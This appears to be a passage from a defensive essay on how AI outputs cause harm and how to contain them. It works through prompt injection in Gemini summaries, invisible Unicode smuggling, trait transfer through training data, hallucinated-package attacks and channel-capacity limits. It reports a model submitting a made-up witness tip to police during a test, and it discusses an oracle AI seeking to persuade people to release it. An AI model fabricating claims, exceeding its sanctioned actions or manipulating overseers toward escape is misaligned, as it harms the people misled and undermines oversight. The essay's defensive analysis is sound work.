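All these attacks act on a model while it reads. Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, and those outputs can influence the model being trained even if the text means nothing. In the clearest case, Cloud and colleagues used number sequences to pass a preference for owls from one model to another.

In one experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls. They had it continue lists of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and about 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model without the preference had no such effect.

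The same method passed on worse traits. Another teacher had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining output gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, while the original model never did.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass on its preferences to a model from the Qwen family, for example. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both models start with the same parameters θ₀, and the teacher's special training moves it a small distance δ, to θ₀ + δ. The student then takes one small training step to make its outputs on some text more like the teacher's. If J is the matrix that describes how outputs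 change with the parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. With squared error as the measure of difference, the student's step is

Δ = ηJᵀJδ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · δ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher and generally moves towards it, even if the text has nothing to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. If the student starts from other parameters, the difference in outputs no longer reflects δ alone and the argument fails. It also covers only one small step, so it doesn't settle how strong the effect is in ordinary training, or how much of it depends on the LoRA method.

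Student models did not pick up the preference when they only read the numbers in a prompt. This separates the effect from prompt injection and explains why a filter has so little to detect. Cloud and colleagues could not reliably detect the traits, either with language models or by reading the data themselves. A developer who knows which model wrote the training data can instead use that data only to train a model with a different base. This requires a record of the data's source but no judgment about its meaning.

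## Harms that pass through both a person and a machine

An injected sentence can make a model write a false summary, which then misleads the doctor who reads it. Many real attacks and accidents work this way. An output passes through several receivers, affecting one through its form and another through its meaning, and the harm comes only at the end. A defence could prevent that harm at any of the handovers.

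### A fake security warning in an email summary

In July 2025, 0din, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, published an attack on Gemini, the Google assistant that can summarise messages in Gmail. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) explains that the attacker sends an email containing an instruction for Gemini, hidden with formatting such as a font size of zero or white text. The recipient sees an ordinary message and asks for a summary. Gemini reads the underlying markup, including the hidden instruction, and ends its summary with a warning that the user's Gmail password has been compromised. The warning includes a phone number that connects callers to the attacker.

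| Step | Acts by | What could break the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The email program displays the message without the hidden instruction | Form | Removing invisible text before the model reads the email |
| Gemini follows the instruction and writes the warning | Meaning | Defences against prompt injection |
| Gmail shows the warning as part of Gemini's summary | Form | Searching summaries for phone numbers and urgent warnings, or marking which text came from the email |
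| The reader believes the warning and calls | Meaning | Knowing that a summary is not an official security alert |

The attack needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter finds only harmless prose.

The first step works because the email program and Gemini interpret the same message differently, as the certificate authority and the browsers did with PayPal's name. Removing invisible text eliminates that difference without anyone having to judge what the text means. A list of forbidden styles will miss some tricks, since text can also be placed off screen. Even a perfect filter would only stop attackers from hiding the instruction. They could still put it in visible text at the bottom of a long newsletter, where users may not notice it because people ask for summaries of things they don't want to read.

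Figueroa also suggests telling the model to ignore hidden content. This is a weaker defence because the model has to follow that instruction over the attacker's, which was written to look like an administrator's.

A month before the disclosure, Google (2025) described protections in Gemini that replace suspicious web addresses in a summary with "suspicious link removed" and can ask the user to confirm risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. The 0din demonstration triggered neither protection, because the warning contained a phone number instead of a link and Gemini took no action beyond writing text. According to TechBriefly (2025), Google said it was adding further defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using the method in real attacks.

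### Characters that only the model can read

That autumn the security company FireTail tested *ASCII smuggling*, a method of hiding text that doesn't depend on formatting. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use, includes *tag characters* that mirror the ordinary keyboard characters but are normally invisible on screen. A language model still receives them along with the rest of the text and can often read them as letters.

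Cyber Security News gives the example of a product review in which shoppers see a few words of praise for a phone, but which also contains an invisible recommendation for a fraudulent shop. When a model summarises the reviews, the recommendation can appear in the summary as normal text. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, describes a similar attack with calendar invitations. The person who opens the event sees a title like "Meeting", but Gemini also reads hidden text in the title when it tells the user about the event.

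The invisible characters act by form on the display, which leaves them out, and by meaning on the model, which reads the words they spell. The model's answer then acts by meaning on the user. The tag characters are easy to remove because they are a short, fixed list, and a program can delete them from any text before the model receives it. The program would need an exception for the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which use these characters. In FireTail's tests, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to strip the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable.

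FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google replied that it would take no action. Google's reason, quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, was that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning tricking a person into doing something harmful. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) took this as leaving responsibility with the user. FireTail then published its findings and a way to detect the characters in a company's logs.

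The researcher, vict0ni, says the attack works because users trust Gemini as a personal assistant that reads their calendars and emails, and writes, "We targeted that trust." A person who would be suspicious of a stranger's invitation may not be suspicious of their own assistant's account of it.

Google was right about where this chain usually ends, but that is a poor reason to leave the first step in place. The user can't check for these characters because the screen doesn't show them, but a program can remove them exactly. Google already removes suspicious links, which also protects people from social engineering, so it evidently considers some such defences worthwhile. The word "only" is accurate just for an assistant that does nothing but write. If the assistant can also send messages, hidden text might make it leak private data without deceiving anyone, which is the danger in Android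 Authority's headline.

### Packages that don't exist

Programmers rarely write all their own code. They also install *packages*, ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A single command with the package's name installs it. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

When a chatbot writes code, it sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. Usually the install command fails and the programmer loses a minute. But if an attacker has noticed that the model tends to invent that name and registered it, the same command installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term *slopsquatting* for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

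| Step | Acts by | What could break the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer believes the chatbot's recommendation | Meaning | Stopping the model from inventing names, or checking who publishes the package |
| The installation program fetches whatever has that exact name | Form | Allowing only packages that someone has reviewed |
| The package's code runs | Form | Running it in a sandbox |

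An early test suggested that people do install such packages. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which invented package names came up more than once. One was `huggingface-cli`, a slightly wrong name for a real tool. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado published a harmless package under that name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Download counts include automated copying and scanning, so the number of developers who installed it was probably much smaller.

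In the first large measurement of the problem, *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Some prompts were real questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and the rest were coding tasks that a model wrote from the descriptions of the 5,000 most popular packages in each language. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'* (2025), 43% of the invented names recurred across queries. This repetition helps attackers, who have to guess a name before the victim's chatbot produces it.

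Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier. These figures from November 2026 replace earlier ones that were about a quarter higher, partly because the earlier method counted some correct code as wrong, as Python code often refers to a package by a name other than the one used to install it. The models did not look anything up, so the rates may not apply to coding agents that search a registry before they answer.

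All five models invented 104 of the same names. An attacker who registers one of these names can reach the users of several companies at once, although the registries' rules block some of the names.

Churilov's study also accidentally tested whether attackers act on such lists. An earlier list of names that all the models invented was public for six months before Churilov noticed. In that time, someone registered 1 of the 104 names now on the list and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, about 1% in each group. The study could have detected only a large effect, but it found no sign of attackers rushing to register published names. One of the 25 new packages was recorded as malware. Most of the others were not inspected, and researchers also register such names to keep attackers from getting them.

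These rates give a rough estimate of how many bad installations to expect. If N is the number of coding answers, h the share that contain an invented name, m the chance that malware is waiting under that name, and c the chance that the developer installs it, then

expected bad installations = N × h × m × c

Across Churilov's five models, about 2.7% of answers contained at least one invented package name, which would be 27,000 in a million answers. The estimates here assume that half of the developers install what the chatbot recommends. If only the one package with a malware record was dangerous, the dangerous share, m, is 1 in 2,282, and there would be about 6 bad installations. If all 25 packages were dangerous, there would be about 150.

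This calculation treats every name as equally common, but an attacker would choose the common ones. Each of the 104 shared names came up about 26 times on average in 199,840 answers, or 130 times per million. If an attacker published malware under one of these names and half of the developers who saw it installed it, there would be about 65 bad installations per million answers. Registering a name is free, so the low estimate depends more on attackers' lack of interest than on any obstacle.

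Checking whether a package exists offers no protection once an attacker has created it, as Spracklen and colleagues point out. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found that half of the names their detector flagged already belonged to low-quality lookalikes on PyPI, all of which would have passed such a check. Their detector caught them with a second stage, a classifier that uses ten features of a package's name and registry record.

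Other defences work on the model. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that giving models relevant package information before they answered reduced the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names while the model is writing them, aiming to eliminate invented ones. But an attacker can exploit any method that treats the registry as a list of good names by getting a malicious package onto it. Churilov found that models still suggest at least 23 names that once held malware. A company's own list of reviewed packages avoids this problem, but someone has to review a package whenever a developer needs a new one.

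If a coding agent runs the installation command itself, no person has to believe the recommendation. This removes the step at which a careful developer might have checked it.

### Commands that a reader pastes

Chatbots' answers to technical questions often include a command for the reader to paste into a terminal. In December 2025 the security company Huntress described how attackers had exploited this. The attackers created conversations with ChatGPT and Grok that looked like advice on freeing disk space on a Mac, and made them public with the chatbots' sharing features. People who searched Google for help found these conversations near the top of the results. Running the command in the advice installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency.

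The text first affected the reader through its meaning, because it looked like helpful instructions on a well-known company's website. It then affected the shell through its form, as a command that the shell ran. Unlike in an attack with terminal escape sequences, the reader could see every character but probably didn't know what they would do.

Output encoding worked as intended here, making the browser display the command as plain text instead of acting on it. The reader then copied that text into a program that would act on it. No web developer can encode output for every program a reader might paste it into.

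Several other defences could stop the attack. The chatbot's provider could look for commands that download and run an unknown program, and add a warning or refuse to let users share them. A terminal could ask for confirmation before it runs pasted text. The reader could ask someone else, or a fresh conversation with a chatbot, what the command does. The provider has an advantage over a typical email filter because it has the whole conversation, including the attacker's requests. But legitimate installation guides also tell people to download and run programs, so a rule strict enough to stop every attack would block a lot of good advice.

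The paper test does not clearly classify pasted commands or invented packages. Someone could type either from a printout, so printing does not prevent the harm, but it still requires a machine to run the command or install the package.

### A false tip to the police

The harm can also pass through a machine first and then reach a person. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. The test had the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for witnesses.

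Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message. The model asked the police to get in touch and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website contained no description of the killer.

The form accepted the text because it was the kind of text the form was for. Nobody attacked anything, and no software malfunctioned. Any harm would have come later, when a detective read the tip and spent time on it or began to suspect the wrong person.

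According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in to websites or registering on them, giving personal details, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but not from submitting forms. A program could enforce a ban on logging in or buying things by watching what the model does, but whether a form submission is destructive depends on who will read it and what they will do. The tip deleted and broke nothing, so a check for damage to the website would have passed it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, the kind of behaviour security tools are built to detect.

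A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives, as Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports. This was fortunate, but spam filters are not a defence to rely on, because one that discards false tips may also discard a real witness's tip. Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), more than two months after the model sent it. Police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them the following week, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

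Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its monitoring worked. This stops the harm at the first step, before there is any text to judge. A narrower rule that let the model read websites but not submit forms would also have stopped the tip, and the model could still have practised on copies of real pages.

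### Which link to break

In each of these chains, the harmful output got past a safeguard that worked as intended. The spam filter correctly found no dangerous link in the email to Gmail, and the police form correctly accepted plain text. A check for one kind of threat covers only the steps where the output poses that kind of threat.

A defender doesn't need to cover every link, however. Suppose the defence at link i stops a fraction bᵢ of the harmful outputs that reach it. In a chain of n links, the share that gets all the way through is

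(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) … (1 − bₙ)

If any one of these fractions is 1, the product is zero, so one complete defence at any stage is enough. Three partial defences that each stop half of the attacks reaching them together let through one in eight. But these fractions come from past attacks, and an attacker who studies all three defences may find a message that passes them all.

A defence that acts on form rather than meaning is usually more likely to be complete, because a program can delete every tag character or refuse every form submission. But it helps only if the harm has to pass through the step it blocks. Deleting tag characters does not stop instructions hidden in white text, and removing both does not stop an instruction in plain sight. A list of approved packages is much harder to get around if the installation program enforces it, because the program checks the package name the same way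 whether a developer typed it, pasted it or left the job to an agent.

The fake Gmail warning has no such link. An attacker can write the instruction in many ways, and the warning can reach the reader as ordinary sentences. A filter on the summary could remove every phone number, but the attacker could ask the reader to reply to the email instead.

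## Limiting how much an output can say

The fake Gmail warning works only because Gemini can write sentences. If Gemini could only label each email "urgent", "reply", "read later" or "junk", the hidden instruction might still get the attacker's email marked urgent, but it couldn't make Gemini mention a stolen password or a phone number. This defence looks more likely than the others to work against meaning-level threats as well as exploits, because a fixed label can't contain a script or an argument.

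### Counting the bits

*Channel capacity* is a term from information theory. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe it as an upper limit on the rate at which messages can pass through a channel within a given tolerance for error. Noise lowers the limit, but a label normally arrives exactly as the model wrote it, so it is enough to count the possible messages. If each answer is one of k options, there are kⁿ possible sequences of n answers, and a sequence carries at most

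log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k bits

| Output | Calculation | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of four labels | log₂ 4 | 2 |
| A thousand such labels | 1,000 × 2 | 2,000 |
| A 1,200-character summary in ordinary English | 1,200 × about 1 | about 1,200 |
| Any 1,200 characters of raw ASCII | 1,200 × 7 | 8,400 |

ASCII is a standard set of 128 characters, so each one takes seven bits (2⁷ = 128). Ordinary English carries much less information per character because readers can predict so much of it. Claude Shannon estimated roughly 1 bit per character by having people guess the next character of a text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) got a similar result by having a language model predict the text of 925 short stories. The figure is approximate. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that the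 estimate keeps falling as the model sees more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) puts long prose by GPT-5 at 0.74 bits per character and human prose at 0.77.

The relevant figure for exploits is 8,400, because an exploit doesn't have to read like English to work on a parser. The lower figure better estimates how much a summary conveys to a person, but it is an average for normal writing, not a limit on what an attacker could fit in.

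A thousand labels can carry more information than the English summary. Together they hold two thousand bits, enough for 285 ASCII characters, which is plenty for a malicious instruction. The instruction is a threat only if something reassembles it from the labels. A user who sees the labels in an inbox won't read a message in them, but an accomplice with access to the list could decode one.

### What remains after an exact match

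In the strictest version of this defence, the operator writes the list of allowed outputs before the model reads anything untrusted. An ordinary program compares the model's output with each entry, rejects anything that isn't identical, and passes on its own stored copy of a matching label. The browser, database or terminal behind it can then receive only the four strings on the list, all of which the operator can test in advance. The program rejects script tags, escape sequences and image addresses because they aren't on the list, so nobody has to know how these attacks work.

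The list of allowed values has to stay fixed, because an attacker who can add an entry can send anything. *The LLMbda Calculus* calls the step where a program starts to treat untrusted data as trusted *endorsement*, and proposes restricted versions of it that developers could add with little effort. If a program endorses only one of n fixed values, an attacker controls at most log₂ n bits of what the program trusts.

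The checker still has to read whatever the model writes, so a flaw in the checker could let an attack through. But comparing short strings takes very simple code, and the program can reject anything over 20 characters before looking further, so developers are more likely to weaken the check by making it too lenient. If the program accepts any answer that contains the word "urgent" and then forwards the whole answer, the check provides hardly any protection. If the program writes rejected answers to an error log, a malicious script in one of them could still run when someone opens the log in a browser or terminal.

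A model could also send information through the time it takes to answer. If it can reply either at once or a second later, each of the four labels can arrive at either time, so an answer carries three bits instead of two. Moskowitz and Kang call this a *timing channel*. The program can close it by releasing answers on a fixed schedule. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets from the guarantee of FIDES, their information-flow system for agents.

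Designers of secure computers have long had to decide how much leakage of this kind to accept. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of a US Defense Department standard from the 1980s, lists less than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It classes anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. But 1 bit per second adds up to 86,400 bits a day, about ten times the capacity of the raw ASCII summary.

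A channel with a low rate can still leak a short message. Moskowitz and Kang imagine a channel whose first bit takes one tick of a clock, the second two ticks, the third four, and so on. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet four bits get through in the first 15 ticks. They therefore propose a "small message criterion", which also considers how long the sensitive message is and how accurately it arrives. For a system that answers in labels, it makes sense to limit the total number of answers as well as the rate.

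The remaining risk is the action attached to each label. If "junk" permanently deletes an email, a wrong label can delete a job offer, much as a valid command deleted the wrong O'Briens. The exact match guarantees that the system will take one of four known actions, but not that the model chose the right one.

### Numbers and fixed choices in agents

Four labels may be enough to sort email, but most agents need more information from the text they read. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested what an agent can do with a slightly wider channel. As in CaMeL, a quarantined model reads untrusted text and a privileged one chooses the actions. The quarantined model may pass the privileged one only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer wrote. Any free text stays in variables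 that the privileged model can't read.

The team built three agents this way. The first shops online, where a malicious review could tell it to leave a product's page. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. Together, the two scores carry at most 2 log₂ 11 bits, or about 6.9. The shopping agent sees only the median scores and the number of reviews, so one malicious review among many has little effect. A seller who writes most of the reviews can still control the median, even without prompt injection.

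The second agent arranges meetings by email. It receives the other person's suggestions as choices from a fixed set of one-hour slots. The test calendars had 63 slots per week, so each suggestion carries about 6 bits.

The third agent fixes software bugs without ever seeing the bug report. It receives only a category for the bug, an estimate of the fix's size, and a list of file and line numbers with the role of each piece of code. A separate planner, which hasn't seen the report either, writes three possible plans. A model that has read the report then picks one and returns only its number, which carries at most 1.6 bits of information.

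| Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Meetings (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The attacks were fixed texts, which would usually make a result of zero less trustworthy. That matters less here because the injected sentences never reach the model that acts. The small gains in the first two rows are probably noise, but the loss in the third is large, with the defended agent fixing about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this loss to how much real bug reports explain in ordinary language. They also needed a lot of trial and error to decide what the quarantined model should report.

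These data types restrict the form of the data more than the amount. A whole number with no upper limit can encode a book, since any ASCII text can be read as one long number. Jacob and colleagues argue that a number can't express an instruction, and they limit the length of lists so that an attacker can't spread a coded message over many values. Limiting the range of each number, as with the review scores, would strengthen the guarantee.

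Costa and colleagues designed FIDES's labels to reflect how much information a value can carry. A true-or-false value ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then let an agent act on a true-or-false answer drawn from untrusted text, because an attacker controls only one bit. In their example, a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, the model extracts the meeting details into a variable, and the agent creates the event without reading them.

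The attacker sends the planner only one bit, which decides whether an event appears. But the details in the variable also come from the email, so the user may open the calendar and find text that the attacker wrote. The attacker can therefore send more to the user than to the planner, so a developer has to count the bits separately for each receiver.

### Valid answers that are wrong

Jacob and colleagues enforce their data types with a feature that most model providers offer, which usually relies on *constrained decoding*. At each step, a language model gives every possible token a probability. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the required format and rescales the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the original probability of token t, the new probability is

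p′(t) = p(t) / Σₐ p(a) for t in A, and 0 otherwise

where the sum runs over all the tokens a in A. Suppose a model is about to answer "I can't tell" and gives 96% of the probability to "I", 3% to "urgent" and 1% to "junk". If only labels are allowed, "urgent" rises to 75%. The receiving program gets a perfectly valid label and no sign that the model was unsure. Adding "unsure" to the list would help, and would raise the capacity only from 2 bits to about 2.3.

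*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) separated form from content in a test of five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, the share of answers that fit the required format ranged from 79% to 100% across the models, and with constraints every answer fit. The constraints also corrected some content, such as prices that a model had written as text instead of numbers. But even with constraints, one model that was supposed to search the web and then send an email produced only the search, and another produced both commands but wrote an email that read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

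Larger models have the same gap between form and content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract facts into a given format, though it did not study constrained decoding. GPT-5.4's answers fitted the format 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values were exactly right. The best model on each kind of source got 83.0% of values right from ordinary text, 67.2% from text scanned from documents and 23.7% from meeting transcripts. The scoring is strict, since it counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American", but a database that expects one exact wording would be equally strict.

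Enforcing a format may fail to improve accuracy, or even reduce it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Llama and Mistral models already produced valid commands, and constraining the format didn't make any more of them correct. In *STAGE* (2026), the constraint raised one small model's share of valid answers by three percentage points but lowered the accuracy of the values by two. *ExtractBench* (2026) suggests this happens because a model that struggles with part of a complicated form can normally leave a field blank, but constrained decoding makes it complete the whole structure.

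In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), the remaining errors were cases where the model chose the wrong option from several valid ones. A format rule can't prevent this, because if "urgent" and "junk" are both on the list, either one satisfies the rule.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

So far the concern has been mistakes and hijacked models. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) ask whether short answers would still be safe if they came from a system far more intelligent than its users that was trying to manipulate them. They consider an *oracle*, an AI system that can act only by answering questions, and assume that it is perfectly contained apart from its answers.

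In their model, the oracle receives a question and makes a single choice among the outputs o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and e, where e is a message that would eventually lead people to release the oracle. Escape earns the highest possible reward, so the oracle chooses e. It's enough to assume, pessimistically, that such a message exists, without knowing what it contains or how it would persuade anyone.

The *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list L of permitted answers, and its designers exclude e from the list. The oracle would still prefer to escape, but no permitted answer would let it. In the most extreme version, it answers one question with yes or no, and it is hard to see how either answer could persuade anyone to release it. If the list has a few dozen answers, people can examine each one. For longer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous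 message and allowing only shorter ones.

Nobody knows what that length is. A human experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues offers some support for the general idea, since the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. But those messages still had dozens of words, and their readers weren't deciding whether to release anything.

The design also assumes that the oracle optimizes only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Splitting a question among several oracles raises the same problem. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can verify the first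 half before running the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Even if every answer in L is safe, a pair of them may not be, and a thousand harmless labels may be harmful as a set for the same reason.

Even a single permitted answer can change the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a toy example in which investors and customers react to a forecast of a company's profit. The actual profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have made 6, a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, but a forecast of 10.5 comes exactly true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has an incentive to announce 10.5, an ordinary-looking number that raises the profit by 75%.

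Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking a low-bandwidth oracle only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Their other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, avoids the problem of an answer's release changing what the best answer is. It earns rewards only on the rare occasions when an automatic system hides its answer from everyone and later checks it against events.

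### When one bit is too many

Suppose someone asks whether sodium bromide is a safe substitute for table salt, and the system can answer only yes or no. "Yes" is one bit, but a reader who believes it may end up in hospital, just like one who believes a persuasive page. The size of the harm depends on the decision the reader bases on the answer. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes the general point that limiting information does not limit harm.

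To limit harm, an operator has to look at what each option could do. Let h(ℓ) be the worst harm that could follow if the model chose option ℓ wrongly. If harms simply add up, the worst result of n answers is

n × max h(ℓ)

where the maximum is over all the options on the list. The number of options, k, doesn't appear. Cutting a list from eight options to two saves two bits per answer, but it makes the worst case no better if the most dangerous option is one of the two that remain. Making "junk" move emails to a folder for 30 days instead of deleting them leaves the capacity at two bits and makes a mistake much cheaper.

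The set templates for summarising computer logs made attacks less successful but still allowed the most dangerous output, a reassuring summary that could conceal a break-in.

The defence works much better if the options contain good advice. For the question about cutting down on salt, a dietitian could write 20 short pages and the model could choose one, which takes about 4.3 bits. The reader then gets a full page of text that the model didn't write, so the script tag, the bromide claim and the instruction to the next AI can appear only if the dietitian put them there. The model might still choose a page about potassium-based salt substitutes for someone with kidney disease, for whom they can be dangerous. The dietitian can foresee that mistake and put a warning on the page.

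So the defence transfers when the operator writes the options, a wrong choice does little damage, and the model gives few enough answers that they can't add up to something worse. Sorting mail, sending customers to the right department and choosing a help page can meet these conditions. Approving a large payment fails the second condition, even though the answer takes only one bit.

Limiting outputs this much rules out most of what people use language models for. The dietitian's 20 pages won't help a user adapt a family recipe, and no list could contain every summary, translation or computer program that someone might ask for. A bare label also leaves out the reasoning, so the reader can't check it. A doctor reading a two-page assessment can notice that it overlooks the patient's diet, but if the output is only the word "healthy", the doctor has to either trust it or assess the patient from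 scratch.

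## Isolating, rewriting, reviewing and proving outputs

A doctor who wants a full assessment instead of one word needs defences that let the model write freely. The system's operators can limit where the text goes, rewrite it before delivery, have someone review it, or accept it only with a proof that a computer can check.

### Isolation

A sandbox or a tight set of permissions works even when no one knows what a program will do, and the operator can delete the sandbox afterwards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

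Isolation also works fairly well on a language model. A quarantined model with no tools can obey an injected instruction only in what it writes, and when the operator clears its context, the instruction is gone. (The Copilot attack that stored a rule in the assistant's memory shows why the operator has to clear that too.)

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, list proposed ways to contain a superintelligent oracle: locking it up physically, denying it any means of moving things, running it in a simulated world, restricting it to yes or no answers, or resetting it after each question. Physical containment does nothing about the answers, which the oracle's keepers still have to read, and resetting the oracle doesn't undo the effect of those answers on them.

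An organisation can apply least privilege to its staff, for example by requiring two signatures on a large payment, so that one deceived employee can't send it alone. This limits what the employee can do but doesn't correct their false belief. A correction may not persuade someone who has read that bromide is a safe salt, because it is just another text.

Nobody can contain a belief once a reader has formed it, so the nearest substitute is to control who reads the text, or when. Anthropic limited who could use its model Claude Mythos by restricting it to security researchers, as Willison noted. If one reader in 100,000 would misuse an output, an audience of a million contains about ten such people, while an audience of 2,000 contains 0.02 on average. Vetting should lower that figure further, but a single leak exposes the output to the larger audience.

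Delaying publication helps if the danger is temporary. Microsoft had fixed the Copilot flaw that EchoLeak exploited before researchers described the attack publicly, so the description was much less use to an attacker. A delay also gives someone time to check. If Internet Wire had held the forged Emulex release long enough to telephone the company, the stock would probably not have fallen. Delay achieves little for weapon instructions, because the chemistry they rely on will not change.

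### Rewriting

A program can rewrite every text into a safer form instead of deciding whether each one is dangerous. *Unicode normalisation* replaces variant characters with standard ones. For example, it turns the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary letters. Stripping markup deletes tags and keeps the words between them. A program can rebuild a file by copying its text and pictures into a new one, leaving behind macros (small programs inside documents) and malformed data. A second model can also paraphrase the text.

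Suppose the chatbot's reply about salt arrives as a document. It contains a script tag written with wide angle brackets, some invisible tag characters, the bromide claim, the instruction to the next AI, and one correct sentence, which advises staying below 2 × 10³ mg of sodium a day.

| Step | Effect on the reply |
| --- | --- |
| Normalise the characters | The wide brackets become ordinary ones, so the script tag would now work in a browser |
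| Delete invisible characters | The hidden text disappears |
| Strip the markup | The script tag disappears |
| Rebuild the file | Macros and malformed data in the old document disappear |
| Paraphrase | The bromide claim and the instruction to the next AI appear in new words |

The order matters because if the program had stripped the markup first, it could have missed the wide brackets, and normalisation would then have turned them into a working tag. The invisible characters need a separate step because the usual form of normalisation does not remove them.

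That type of normalisation, known as NFKC, is supposed to change only the form of the text, but it also turns a superscript 3 into a plain 3. The previously correct sentence now wrongly recommends staying below 2 × 103 mg, or 206 mg, about a tenth of the intended limit.

Decoding an image into pixels and saving it as a new file destroys most malformed data that might exploit an image viewer, but leaves any text in the image readable. The decoder still has to parse the original file, so it should run in a sandbox. Keeping only one frame of an animation protects people with epilepsy from flashing.

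The bromide claim survives every step, and it has to if the rewriting is any good. Let m(x) be the meaning of a text x, and let R be a rewriter that preserves meaning, so that m(R(x)) = m(x). If the harm to a reader depends only on meaning, it is some function h(m(x)), and then

h(m(R(x))) = h(m(x))

so rewriting changes nothing for that reader. A paraphrasing model could drop the claim, but only by judging it false, and at that point it is working as a fact-checker.

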